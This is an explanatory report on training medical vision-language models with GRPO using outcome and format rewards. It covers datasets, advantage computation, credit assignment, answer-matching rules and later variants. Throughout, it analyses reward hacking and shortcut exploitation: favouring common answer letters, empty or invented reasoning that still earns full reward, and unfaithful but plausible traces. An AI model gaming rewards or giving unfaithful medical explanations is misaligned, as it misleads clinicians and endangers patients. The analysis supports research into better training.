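# Training medical vision-language models with GRPO by rewarding the final diagnosis

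## Medical image models that explain their answers

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes a medical image and text as input and writes text in reply. Given a chest X-ray and a question about it, the model can name the abnormality it rates most likely. Since early 2025, developers have also trained these models to write out their reasoning before the answer, often with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In the usual medical version, the score depends on the final answer and on whether the output has the right format, but not on the content of the reasoning.

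Developers want medical image models to explain their reasoning because doctors have to decide whether to trust the answers. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) counted more than 35 AI devices for chest X-rays cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, along with 10 open-source VLMs, as of early 2026. They argue that patient safety and regulatory oversight depend on understanding how such models reach an answer. However, a model's answers can improve without its explanations becoming more reliable.

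### Questions, answers and reasoning traces

Most VLMs combine an image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model takes in along with the words of the question. The language model then generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything before each token as input. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence the answer, though the design doesn't guarantee that it does.

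Developers usually train and test these models on visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a written question about an image. The questions come in several formats. For *PathOPEN* (2026), a dataset of microscope images of tissue, two clinical pathologists wrote open-ended, yes/no, and five-option multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice suits automatic scoring best because a program only has to compare one letter with an answer key.

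*MedVLM-R1* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. The model is shown a CT scan of the abdomen and asked which abnormality it shows, with gastritis, arthritis, appendicitis and urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract) as the options. The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and a single letter between another. The model identified the scan as a CT of the abdomen and pelvis, wrote that stones are a consistent finding in urolithiasis, and correctly chose urolithiasis.

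The text before the answer letter is the reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. The model generates it the same way it generates the answer, so it is not a log of the computation inside the network. For this item, Pan and colleagues wondered whether the model had fitted an explanation to an answer it had already chosen.

### Copying examples and reinforcing good outputs

The most common way to adapt a general VLM to medicine is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers give the model an image, a question and an example output, and adjust the network so that each successive token of the example becomes more probable. If the examples contain only the letter of the correct answer, the model learns to write only a letter. To teach it to write reasoning too, developers need examples that include reasoning.

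Reinforcement learning trains a model on outputs it writes itself. A rule or a second model assigns each output a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely and the rest less likely. This requires a way to recognise good outputs, but nobody has to write them in advance. An outcome reward depends on the final answer and not on the content of the reasoning trace, while a process reward scores the steps of the trace. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check of the answer to supply the reward.

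Pan and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning partly because, they argued, SFT on bare answers encourages shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer without the medical finding that should justify it. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the same argument in *Med-R1*. But an outcome reward draws on the same answer key as SFT on bare answers, so a shortcut that leads to the right letter still earns the full reward. Pan and colleagues trained their SFT comparison model and their GRPO model on the same number of question-answer pairs, 600. Reinforcement learning added no medical knowledge to those pairs, but it let the model try out different texts on the way to the answer.

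### Why expert reasoning is scarce

Hospitals hold enormous archives of images and reports, but a concise report records the radiologist's conclusions and leaves out the hypotheses, doubts and rival diagnoses considered along the way. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a web platform built to record this missing reasoning. Radiologists spoke their thoughts aloud while reading each case and then corrected the transcript.

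Crowdworkers can write reasoning for everyday tasks, but medical reasoning takes experienced clinicians, and Lai and colleagues call the cost of collecting it prohibitive. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say that each step should also point to the region of the image that supports it, which adds to the work. Their dataset of 12,000 brain MRI images took about 2,100 hours of expert labour, including annotation by three doctors and translation into other languages. For *MammoExpert* (2026), a set of mammograms with reasoning steps, nine senior radiologists with an average of 15 years' experience worked through each image in three phases.

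In two projects, reasoning took about seven times as long to collect per item as short questions and answers. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, obtained 3,515 question-answer pairs with 60 hours of specialist contributions, or about one minute per pair. Sharma and colleagues collected 103,592 spoken reasoning traces for chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The traces averaged 6.9 minutes each, or roughly 11,900 hours in total. Their dataset covers only chest X-rays and appeared more than a year after the first medical GRPO models.

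Some expert reasoning is already published. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) uses 8,067 teaching cases from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed radiology database whose cases include notes on the diagnostic reasoning. A language model can also write the reasoning traces, but Le-Duc and colleagues object that such text is prone to factual mistakes and irrelevant content that is hard to filter out, and that it often doesn't link its claims to specific parts of the image.

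Answers are more plentiful than written explanations. *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) drew on 73 existing datasets in which every image had a label, such as the name of a disease, and turned the labels into questions. An image labeled "chronic lymphocytic leukemia" became an item asking for the diagnosis of the cancer cells. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, rephrased the questions and wrote the incorrect options. This produced 127,995 items, which can be used with an outcome reward without a clinician writing out any reasoning. Outcome rewards therefore appealed to developers who wanted models to explain their answers but had no written explanations to train them on.

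### From mathematics to medical images

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* to make reinforcement learning for mathematics use fewer computing resources. It modifies Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an output is likely to be. GRPO removes the second network and compares each output with the others sampled for the same question. An output's advantage is how much better or worse it scores than its group, and this determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it.

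In that first version a trained reward model supplied the scores, and Shao and colleagues tried both outcome and process rewards. GRPO therefore does not require the reward to measure anything in particular.

The answer-only recipe became prominent in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers replaced the trained reward model with fixed rules for reasoning tasks because they had seen trained reward models lead to reward hacking, in which outputs score well without doing what the designers intended. One rule rewarded a correct final answer, and another rewarded putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. The researchers did not constrain the reasoning itself because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

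Under these rules, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces helped it reach right answers, but they were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained the final R1 model on thousands of examples that were easier to read and added a reward for keeping to one language.

Pan and colleagues released MedVLM-R1 for radiology questions in February 2025 and described it as the first medical VLM to produce explicit reasoning through GRPO. Lai and colleagues followed in March with Med-R1, which covers eight kinds of imaging, from CT to photographs of the retina. Both teams started from the same small general model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and rewarded it for following the required format and choosing the correct answer letter. Both reported higher average accuracy than with supervised fine-tuning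 (SFT).

Papers from September 2026 still use this reward design. *InfiMed2* (2026), a medical model, is rewarded for format and answer accuracy, weighted one to nine. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) gives a point for a correct answer and a penalty for a malformed one. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical AI agents, lists RLVR as a standard training method in its own right, alongside SFT.

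### The datasets behind the scores

Six datasets recur in this research, most of them as both training material and test:

- VQA-RAD, the dataset of Lau and colleagues, has 315 scans of the head, chest and abdomen. Fifteen clinical trainees wrote its questions, and about half of the answers are "yes" or "no".
- SLAKE has 642 images and 14,028 questions in English and Chinese, according to the review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024). Doctors selected the questions from a prepared list or reworded them, as the survey *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021) explains.
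- PathVQA has 32,799 questions on 4,998 pathology images. He, Zhang and Mou (2020), in *PathVQA*, generated them from captions in textbooks and digital libraries and then checked them by hand.
- PMC-VQA, which *PMC-VQA* (2023) introduced, is a large set of machine-generated questions about figures and captions from online scientific papers.
- OmniMedVQA is the collection that Hu and colleagues built from labels, with 118,010 images of 12 kinds.
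- MedMNIST contains no questions at all. For its second version, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *MedMNIST v2*, shrank some 708,000 flat images and 10,000 three-dimensional ones to a width of 28 pixels and gave each a class label.

The datasets vary in quality. Pathologists rated PathOPEN above a filtered version of PathVQA for answer quality and for how well the answers fit the image. VQA-RAD's official train-test split leaks information from the test items into the training items, so *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different split.

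About 57% of the items in OmniMedVQA require identifying a disease, while 19,427 require only identifying the type of image. A model can therefore sometimes earn the reward for a "correct diagnosis" by recognizing that the picture is an X-ray.

### Four properties of a reasoning trace

People who call a model's reasoning "good" may mean any of four things. Reasoning is sound if its steps are medically true and support the conclusion. It is visually grounded if the answer and the findings stated in support of it depend on what the image contains, so that a relevant change in the image would change them. It is faithful if the stated reasoning is what led the model to its answer. It is plausible if it looks convincing to the reader, whether or not it is sound or faithful.

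Papers use "faithful" in different senses. Le-Duc and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when the text matches the visual evidence, which is closer to visual grounding. Sharma and colleagues use "unfaithful" as this report does, for plausible-sounding explanations disconnected from the model's internal computations.

In an invented case, a breathless patient has a chest X-ray. It shows fluid around the base of the right lung (a pleural effusion), which blurs the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The heart is a normal size. The options are (A) air around the lung, (B) pleural effusion, (C) a broken rib and (D) no abnormality. Each trace in the table ends in the correct answer, B, but has only one of the four properties.

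| Only property present | What the trace says | How the model got there |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | "Corner right low is blur blur, fluid make this, fluid round lung effusion is. B." | The model picks effusion whenever it is on offer and adds a stock description, which happens to be true of this patient. A blank image would have produced the same text, the text played no part in the choice, and the garbled wording puts readers off. |
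| Visual grounding | "The lower right corner is blurred. Blurring there proves a broken rib, so the answer is effusion." | The white area at the base of the lung led the model to B, and the blurring it mentions is really there. The step about the rib is false, had no influence on the answer, and would strike any doctor as absurd. |
| Faithfulness | "B is the right letter more often than the others, so B." | This is exactly how the model chose. The trace offers no medical support for the answer, makes no use of the image, and would convince no clinician. |
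| Plausibility | "The heart is enlarged and fluid obscures the lower left corner, as is typical of heart failure. This indicates a pleural effusion." | The heart is normal and the fluid is on the right. The model wrote the text without using the image and chose B out of habit. A reader who does not check the scan may well believe it. |

With the layout in order, an outcome reward gives all four traces the same score.

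Real traces are rarely such pure cases. In another item from Pan and colleagues, an MRI scan shows a spine and the options are stomach ulcer, nerve compression, cord pathology and liver cirrhosis. The model ruled out the stomach and liver options because the scan showed neither organ. This elimination is sound and appears to rest on the image, at least on which part of the body is in view. The model then correctly chose cord pathology over nerve compression, but it gave no reason for that choice, which was the step that required a diagnosis.

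## How GRPO turns a correct diagnosis into a training signal

GRPO training repeats a cycle of sampling, scoring and updating. Pan and colleagues ran 300 of these cycles in about four hours on two GPUs. The score doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning trace, but each update changes the probability of every token in it.

### Scoring a group of outputs

Let $v$ be the image, $q$ the question together with its instructions, and $G$ the number of outputs in a group. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the image, the question and the text so far. Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network.

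At the start of a step, the program copies the current policy, $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, and uses the copy to generate the outputs $o_1, \dots, o_G$. It draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the outputs usually differ even for the same input. Pan and colleagues used a group size $G$ of 6 outputs per question, *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 10, and Shao and colleagues used 64 for mathematics.

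Each output $o_i$ then earns a reward $r_i$. In the scheme of Pan and colleagues, this is one point for the prescribed format plus up to one point for the answer, under a rule that matches the answer to the key. The program converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean makes the score relative to the model's other attempts. The standard deviation, std, measures how far the group's rewards spread around their mean. Dividing by it puts groups with small and large differences in reward on a common scale.

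Take again the invented X-ray of the breathless patient. It shows fluid around the base of the right lung and a heart of normal size, and the correct answer is B, pleural effusion. Suppose the model produces these six outputs, all in the right format:

| Trace | How it reaches the letter | Letter | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lower right corner is blurred, which indicates fluid around the lung." | Sound reasoning | B | 2 | +1 |
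| "No rib is broken, no air surrounds the lung, and the image is not normal. That leaves effusion." | Elimination | B | 2 | +1 |
| "The heart is enlarged, which points to heart failure and so to an effusion." | Invented finding | B | 2 | +1 |
| "The lower right corner is blurred, which indicates fluid around the lung." | Sound reasoning, then a slip in the letter | A | 1 | −1 |
| "The right lung has collapsed, so air must surround it." | Invented finding | A | 1 | −1 |
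| "Both lungs are clear." | Missed finding | D | 1 | −1 |

The mean reward is 1.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of (2 − 1.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get (1 − 1.5) / 0.5 = −1. Some versions, including the one in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), divide by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation. The advantages would then be about ±0.91.

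### Updating the model

The update raises the probability of tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in outputs with a negative one. To track the change, the program compares the new policy with the saved copy at each token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid v, q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t} \mid v, q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of output $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is all the text before it in that output. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more probable since sampling. Training then changes $\theta$ to increase the objective, which Shao and colleagues define as follows (with the image added here and the notation slightly changed):

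$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over training questions and sampled groups, $J_i$ is the contribution of output $i$, and $L_i$ is the number of tokens in that output. The formula averages over the tokens of each output, then over the outputs in the group. Pan et al. and Lai et al. write the objective with one ratio for the whole output instead of one per token, but either way a single advantage applies to the whole output.

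The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the objective if its advantage is positive, but raising it further brings no gain. If the advantage is negative, the gain stops once the probability has fallen by 20%. Because the objective uses the smaller (min) of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping removes the incentive to overshoot but keeps the incentive to correct a move in the wrong direction.

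Clipping matters only when the program updates the model several times on the same outputs. At the first update, the model is still identical to the saved copy, so every ratio is 1. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch of samples.

The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which for Pan and colleagues is the model as it was before training. It uses an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

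$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t} \mid v, q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid v, q, o_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t} \mid v, q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid v, q, o_{i,<t})} - 1$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. For example, if training has doubled a token's probability, the penalty is 0.5 − log 0.5 − 1, or about 0.19, before multiplication by $\beta$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Shao and colleagues used 0.04, and Rui and colleagues used 0.01.

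The drift penalty is the only part of the objective that acts on the wording of the trace independently of the reward. It favours text the reference model would have written, which helps keep the trace readable. But if the reference model tends to describe enlarged hearts that aren't there, the penalty favours those false descriptions too.

### What replaces PPO's second network

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses the same clipped ratio but computes advantages against a different baseline, the level of reward that counts as neither good nor bad. PPO's baseline comes from a second network, the value network, which estimates the remaining reward from the unfinished output. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

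Shao and colleagues dropped the value network to save memory and computation, and also because it is hard to train. The reward usually arrives only at the last token, but the network has to make an accurate estimate at every token. Lai and colleagues describe GRPO as using computing resources 50% more efficiently than PPO, and attribute this both to the missing value network and to the use of fixed rules instead of a trained reward model.

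PPO usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at each token, so the penalty affects the advantages. In GRPO, Shao and colleagues put the penalty directly into the objective instead, so the advantage is only a comparison of rewards.

PPO's advantages can differ from one token to the next, so a good value network could put most of the penalty for the fourth output on the wrong letter at the end. GRPO loses this ability by omitting the value network. But a value network learns from the same rewards, so if the invented enlarged heart reliably led to the letter B, an accurate value network would rate that sentence as highly as a true finding.

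### The same credit for every token

Credit assignment means deciding which parts of an output deserve credit or blame for its result. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token of an output the same advantage. In the example, the sound reasoning, the elimination and the invented heart finding all get +1 on every token. The fourth output gets −1 on every token, including those in a sentence that also appears word for word in the sound reasoning.

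Other papers describe the same property. *DyCo-RL* (2026), on general visual reasoning, points out that a token reading a value from the image gets the same signal as a token drawing a conclusion from earlier text. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) trains a medical model that can request more of a patient's data before answering. Everything the model writes over several turns shares one advantage, while the data it gets back receives no training signal.

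GRPO doesn't assign credit separately to the parts of an output, but comparing outputs partly makes up for this. The first and fourth outputs are identical until the answer letter, so at the first update the +1 and the −1 on their shared sentence cancel. The pair still makes B more likely and A less likely after that sentence, as it should, but the sentence itself gains nothing from the pair, even though it is sound. The sentence about the enlarged heart appears in no wrong output, so it keeps its full +1.

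Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived a general formula for this comparison. It applies to rewards that only distinguish right from wrong, and it leaves out clipping and the drift penalty. The update for one question is then

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The term $\bar{s}_+$ is the average, over the right outputs, of the parameter change that would most directly make each output more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average over the wrong outputs. Training therefore moves the model towards what its right outputs have in common and away from what its wrong outputs have in common. Over many questions, a way of reasoning gains if it accompanies right letters more often than the alternatives do, whatever the reason for that association.

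### Groups that teach nothing

The comparison needs at least one output that scored differently from the rest. If all six outputs earn 2 points, the mean is 2 and every difference from it is zero. The same happens if all six are well formed but wrong and earn 1 point each. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and only the drift penalty can still change the model.

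A group whose answers are all correct might contain five sound reasoning traces and one with an invented finding, but the model would learn nothing from the difference under GRPO. In a group whose answers are all wrong, the model also gets no information about the correct answer, because the answer key affects training only through the rewards. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the answer check works correctly in these groups and that ordinary training charts don't show the lost signal.

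If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the outputs are independent, the chance of a unanimous group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With six outputs, the chance of a unanimous group is about 3% when $p$ is 0.5, but 53% when $p$ is 0.9, so training on a fixed set of questions loses signal as the model improves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. With eight outputs per problem, 44% of groups would be unanimous. With 64 outputs, 17% still would be, partly because the model had solved about 11% of the problems either always or never.

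The share can be higher in medicine. In *GRASP*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended medical questions with answers of one to three words. During the first pass through the data, about four in five groups of eight outputs were all correct or all wrong.

### What the format reward checks

Pan and colleagues give the format point if each of the four markers (two around the reasoning and two around the answer) appears exactly once and there is no text outside them. This format lets the program find the answer so it can score it. In *MedReasoner*, Yan, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to locate regions in medical images and gave format rewards for a well-structured reasoning block and a valid answer block. They state that these rewards do not assess whether the reasoning is correct or good.

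A nearly empty trace can therefore earn the full 2 points. For a spine MRI, Pan and colleagues' model wrote only "To determine the correct observation from this spine MRI, let's analyze the image." It then gave the correct letter. This output meets both rules, although the trace contains no finding or inference.

Some developers add stricter layout rules. *OpenMedReason* (2026) subtracts 2 points for repeated markers or for an answer placed before the reasoning, and 1 point for an opening marker with no matching closing marker. Requiring the reasoning to come first helps somewhat with faithfulness, because text written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

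Format rules can also remove the reasoning trace. Lai and colleagues trained a second version of their model with the same accuracy rule and training algorithm, but asked for only the answer and gave no reward if any text appeared outside the answer markers. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains text-only language models, drops format rewards on the grounds that they can hinder exploration.

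Once every output in a group is well formed, the format reward has no effect, whatever its weight, because subtracting the mean removes any amount that all outputs share. Rui and colleagues weight the answer at 0.8 and the format at 0.2, so the six example outputs would earn 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages are again +1 and −1.

When formats differ, the format reward can reinforce wrong diagnoses. Suppose all six outputs give the wrong letter and one also lacks a marker. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The malformed output gets an advantage of about −2.24, and the other five each get about +0.45. Training then makes those five wrong diagnoses and their traces more likely because they are correctly formatted. To address this kind of problem, Dong and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions,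 so that small differences in secondary rewards don't become large advantages.

### Later variants

Researchers have changed several terms of the objective since 2025. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") to correct two biases. One comes from dividing by the output's length, $L_i$. If two wrong outputs of 50 and 200 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token of the longer output gets a quarter of the penalty that each token of the shorter one gets. Wrong answers can therefore grow longer during training, while short right answers are reinforced more strongly per token.

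Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's formula may account for part of the growth in output length that developers often take as a sign that a model is learning to reason. When they removed the formula's division by response length in training on mathematics, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not drop.

The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with seven right answers and one wrong, the standard deviation for a right-or-wrong reward is only 0.33, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one +0.38. The division gives lopsided groups a larger share of the update than they get in Dr. GRPO, but evenly split groups still get more weight. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the weight is 0.33 for the seven-to-one group and 0.5 for an evenly split one, compared with 0.11 and 0.25 without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026),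 a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore overstates the effect when it concludes that GRPO concentrates on nearly decided questions and almost neglects contested ones.

The practical gain from Dr. GRPO may be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants on school mathematics, using a model with about a billion parameters. After 80 steps, two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. The average gain of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs. *OpenMedReason* trains a medical model with the Dr. GRPO objective and rewards format and a correct answer.

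*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes more changes:

- It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops earning credit at 0.012, which makes it hard for rare wordings to spread.
- It discards all-right and all-wrong groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones.
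- It averages over all tokens in the group together, so each token counts equally and long outputs carry more weight.
- It drops the drift penalty and adds a penalty for outputs that approach the maximum length.

With these changes, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% under standard GRPO. *DAPO* also warns that penalising outputs cut off at the length limit can punish sound reasoning for being long. In medicine, *CARE* (2026) uses DAPO to train models that answer questions, and *MedMO* (2026) adopts the higher clipping limit and the averaging over tokens but keeps the drift penalty.

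Other variants address problems specific to medical data. To stop common types of data from dominating training, *QoQ-Med* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to questions from types that are rare in the batch or on which the model earns low rewards. This extra weight is the same for all outputs for a given question, so it doesn't favour one correct trace over another.

Dong and colleagues keep the unanimous groups that *DAPO* discards. They add a small bonus to every output in an all-right group and a small penalty to every output in an all-wrong one. The penalty is larger when the model usually answers correctly, since complete failure is then more surprising. For questions the model doesn't always get right, they also apply supervised fine-tuning to the answer alone. They keep the model's own reasoning, replace its answer with the correct one, and train the model to produce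 that answer after that reasoning. The model learns to give the correct answer even when its reasoning argued for a different one, but it doesn't learn to copy the reasoning itself.

None of these changes to the algorithm makes an answer-only reward depend on the content of the trace. In the example, swapping the sound trace with the one about the enlarged heart would leave all six rewards and advantages the same. No term in the objective depends on whether the heart is enlarged. Length normalisation and length penalties depend on the number of tokens, and clipping and the drift penalty depend on the tokens' probabilities.

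To distinguish those two traces, developers have to change the reward. Dong and colleagues' reward includes a term for the similarity between the image and the reasoning, which a separate model computes, so it is not a pure outcome reward. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) goes further and adjusts the advantage for individual reasoning steps.

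## What counts as a correct diagnosis

An outcome reward needs an automatic way to decide whether a diagnosis is correct. Here, a diagnosis is verifiable if there is a stored reference answer and a program can tell whether the model's answer means the same thing. Because the program checks the answer against the reference rather than the patient's actual condition, the reward can be wrong if the comparison is inaccurate or the reference is wrong.

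### A letter from a list

Even with multiple-choice questions, developers have to decide how to score an answer such as "B: pleural effusion". Pan and colleagues give one point for the correct letter alone and half a point for the right choice in the wrong form, such as the letter plus an explanation or the option's text without its letter. Lai and colleagues give full credit to any answer that begins with the correct letter.

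The half point can turn a difference in wording into a large training signal. Suppose six outputs for the breathless patient's X-ray all choose effusion, but three write "B" and three write "B: pleural effusion". Including the format point, the first three earn 2 points each and the other three earn 1.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO then discourages three correct diagnoses as strongly as it discouraged the wrong ones in the earlier example. The more lenient rule, taken literally, would wrongly accept "A pleural effusion is present" as a choice of option A.

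A blind guess among four options earns the answer reward a quarter of the time. In a group of six such guesses, there is an 82% chance that at least one is right. If exactly one is right, that guess and the reasoning before it get an advantage of about +2.24. This luck averages out over many questions, because no way of reasoning makes a blind guess more likely to be right.

When some answer letters are correct more often than others, a model can earn extra reward by favoring those letters. According to *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), the correct letter is B or C for 112,033 of the 152,603 training questions in PMC-VQA, or 73%. A model that always answered C would earn the reward on 38% of the training questions without using the images. Always answering B would score 32% on the test set. Developers can remove this shortcut by shuffling the options.

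Ruling out options, as in the spine MRI example, also makes a guess more likely to be right. Lai and colleagues show an abdominal CT scan with pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis and osteoporosis as the options. A model that recognizes the abdomen can rule out the first two, and guessing between the other two will then be right half the time.

Many OmniMedVQA questions don't ask for a diagnosis. In the open-access part that Lai and colleagues used, 55,387 of the 88,996 questions (62%) concern disease diagnosis. Most of the others ask about anatomy (16,448) or the type of imaging (11,565).

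Under some answer keys, true answers also count as wrong. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the question is what can be seen in a chest X-ray, and the options are lungs, bladder, brain and heart. Only "lungs" counts as correct, although a chest X-ray normally shows the heart too.

### A finding or a category

For a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a pleural effusion?", the program again checks only for an exact match, but a blind guess is right half the time. If only 10% of the training images show an effusion, a model that always answers "no" earns the reward on 90% of them. A simple right-or-wrong reward also scores a missed effusion and a false alarm the same, although their consequences for a patient can differ greatly. A correct "yes" earns the full reward even if the reasoning places the fluid around the wrong lung.

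A question about a marked region needs more than a yes-or-no answer. In *MedReason-R1*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on chest CT slices. They marked the abnormal area with a box and pasted an enlarged copy of it into the corner of the image. The model had to choose one of seven categories, such as emphysema, pulmonary nodules or masses, and pleural effusion or thickening. It earned 1 point for the format, 1 for naming a valid category and 2 for the correct one.

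A wrong answer in the right form therefore gets 2 of the 4 points. The validity point is meant to keep answers within the list, and adding it raised accuracy from 50.86% to 52.18%. But it also penalizes reasonable answers outside the list. "Pneumonia" is a common cause of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but it isn't one of the seven categories, so it would lose both the validity point and the 2 points for correctness.

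Broad categories also hide clinically important differences. One category covers both nodules and masses, so the reward is the same whether the model judges a growth to be a harmless scar or a cancer. Because the box shows the model where to look, the reward doesn't measure whether it could have found the abnormality by itself.

### A diagnosis in free text

A blind guess is almost never correct when a question has no answer options. Open-ended questions are also harder, and Pan and colleagues report that their model did substantially worse on them. But the program that scores the answers has to recognize different names for the same disease.

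Exact matching is a poor test of whether a diagnosis is correct. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) turned multiple-choice medical exam questions into open-ended ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.89% right by exact matching, but 49.20% when a language model judged whether its answers were equivalent to the correct ones. An exact-match reward would have been zero for more than three quarters of the answers that the judge accepted.

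Word-overlap scores are less strict. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. A common form of ROUGE-1 combines that share with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The table shows both scores for invented answers about the breathless patient, with "pleural effusion" as the reference.

| Answer | Medically correct? | Exact match | Average of BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 |
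|---|---|---|---|
| "Pleural effusion" | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| "Fluid around the lung" | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| "No pleural effusion" | No, the opposite | 0 | 0.73 |
| "Pericardial effusion" | No, this is fluid around the heart | 0 | 0.50 |

Both wrong answers score higher than the correct paraphrase, so GRPO would reinforce them over it. *Breaking Failure Cascades* adds a measure of meaning. Its answer reward is

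$$R_{\text{ans}} = 0.25 \times (\text{ROUGE-1} + \text{BLEU-1}) + 0.5 \times \text{BERTScore}$$

BERTScore compares the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words, so "fluid" can earn credit for being close to "effusion". But opposites such as "left" and "right" can also score as close, because they often appear in similar contexts.

The weights in such a formula don't determine how much each part influences training, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. If the similarity score ranges from 0.95 to 0.98 within a group while the word overlap ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the overlap will dominate the advantages, even with half the weight.

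*GEMeX-RMCoT* (2025) uses a reward based on meaning instead of BLEU for open-ended answers, because BLEU captures essential medical content poorly. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) uses exam questions without their options and rewards answers for sharing medical concepts with the reference answer. Matching concepts can handle synonyms, but shared concepts alone don't show whether the answer affirms or denies them.

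### Language models as judges

A language model can judge paraphrases and negations better than a word count can. In *CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which covers text-only medical questions in 13 languages, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares each free-text answer with the reference and scores it from 0 to 1. It can give partial credit when a response reaches the correct conclusion through clinically valid reasoning, so the score depends partly on the reasoning and is not a pure outcome reward. *Toward Effective Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Medical VQA in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward, in which a judge scores the reasoning text instead of the answer.

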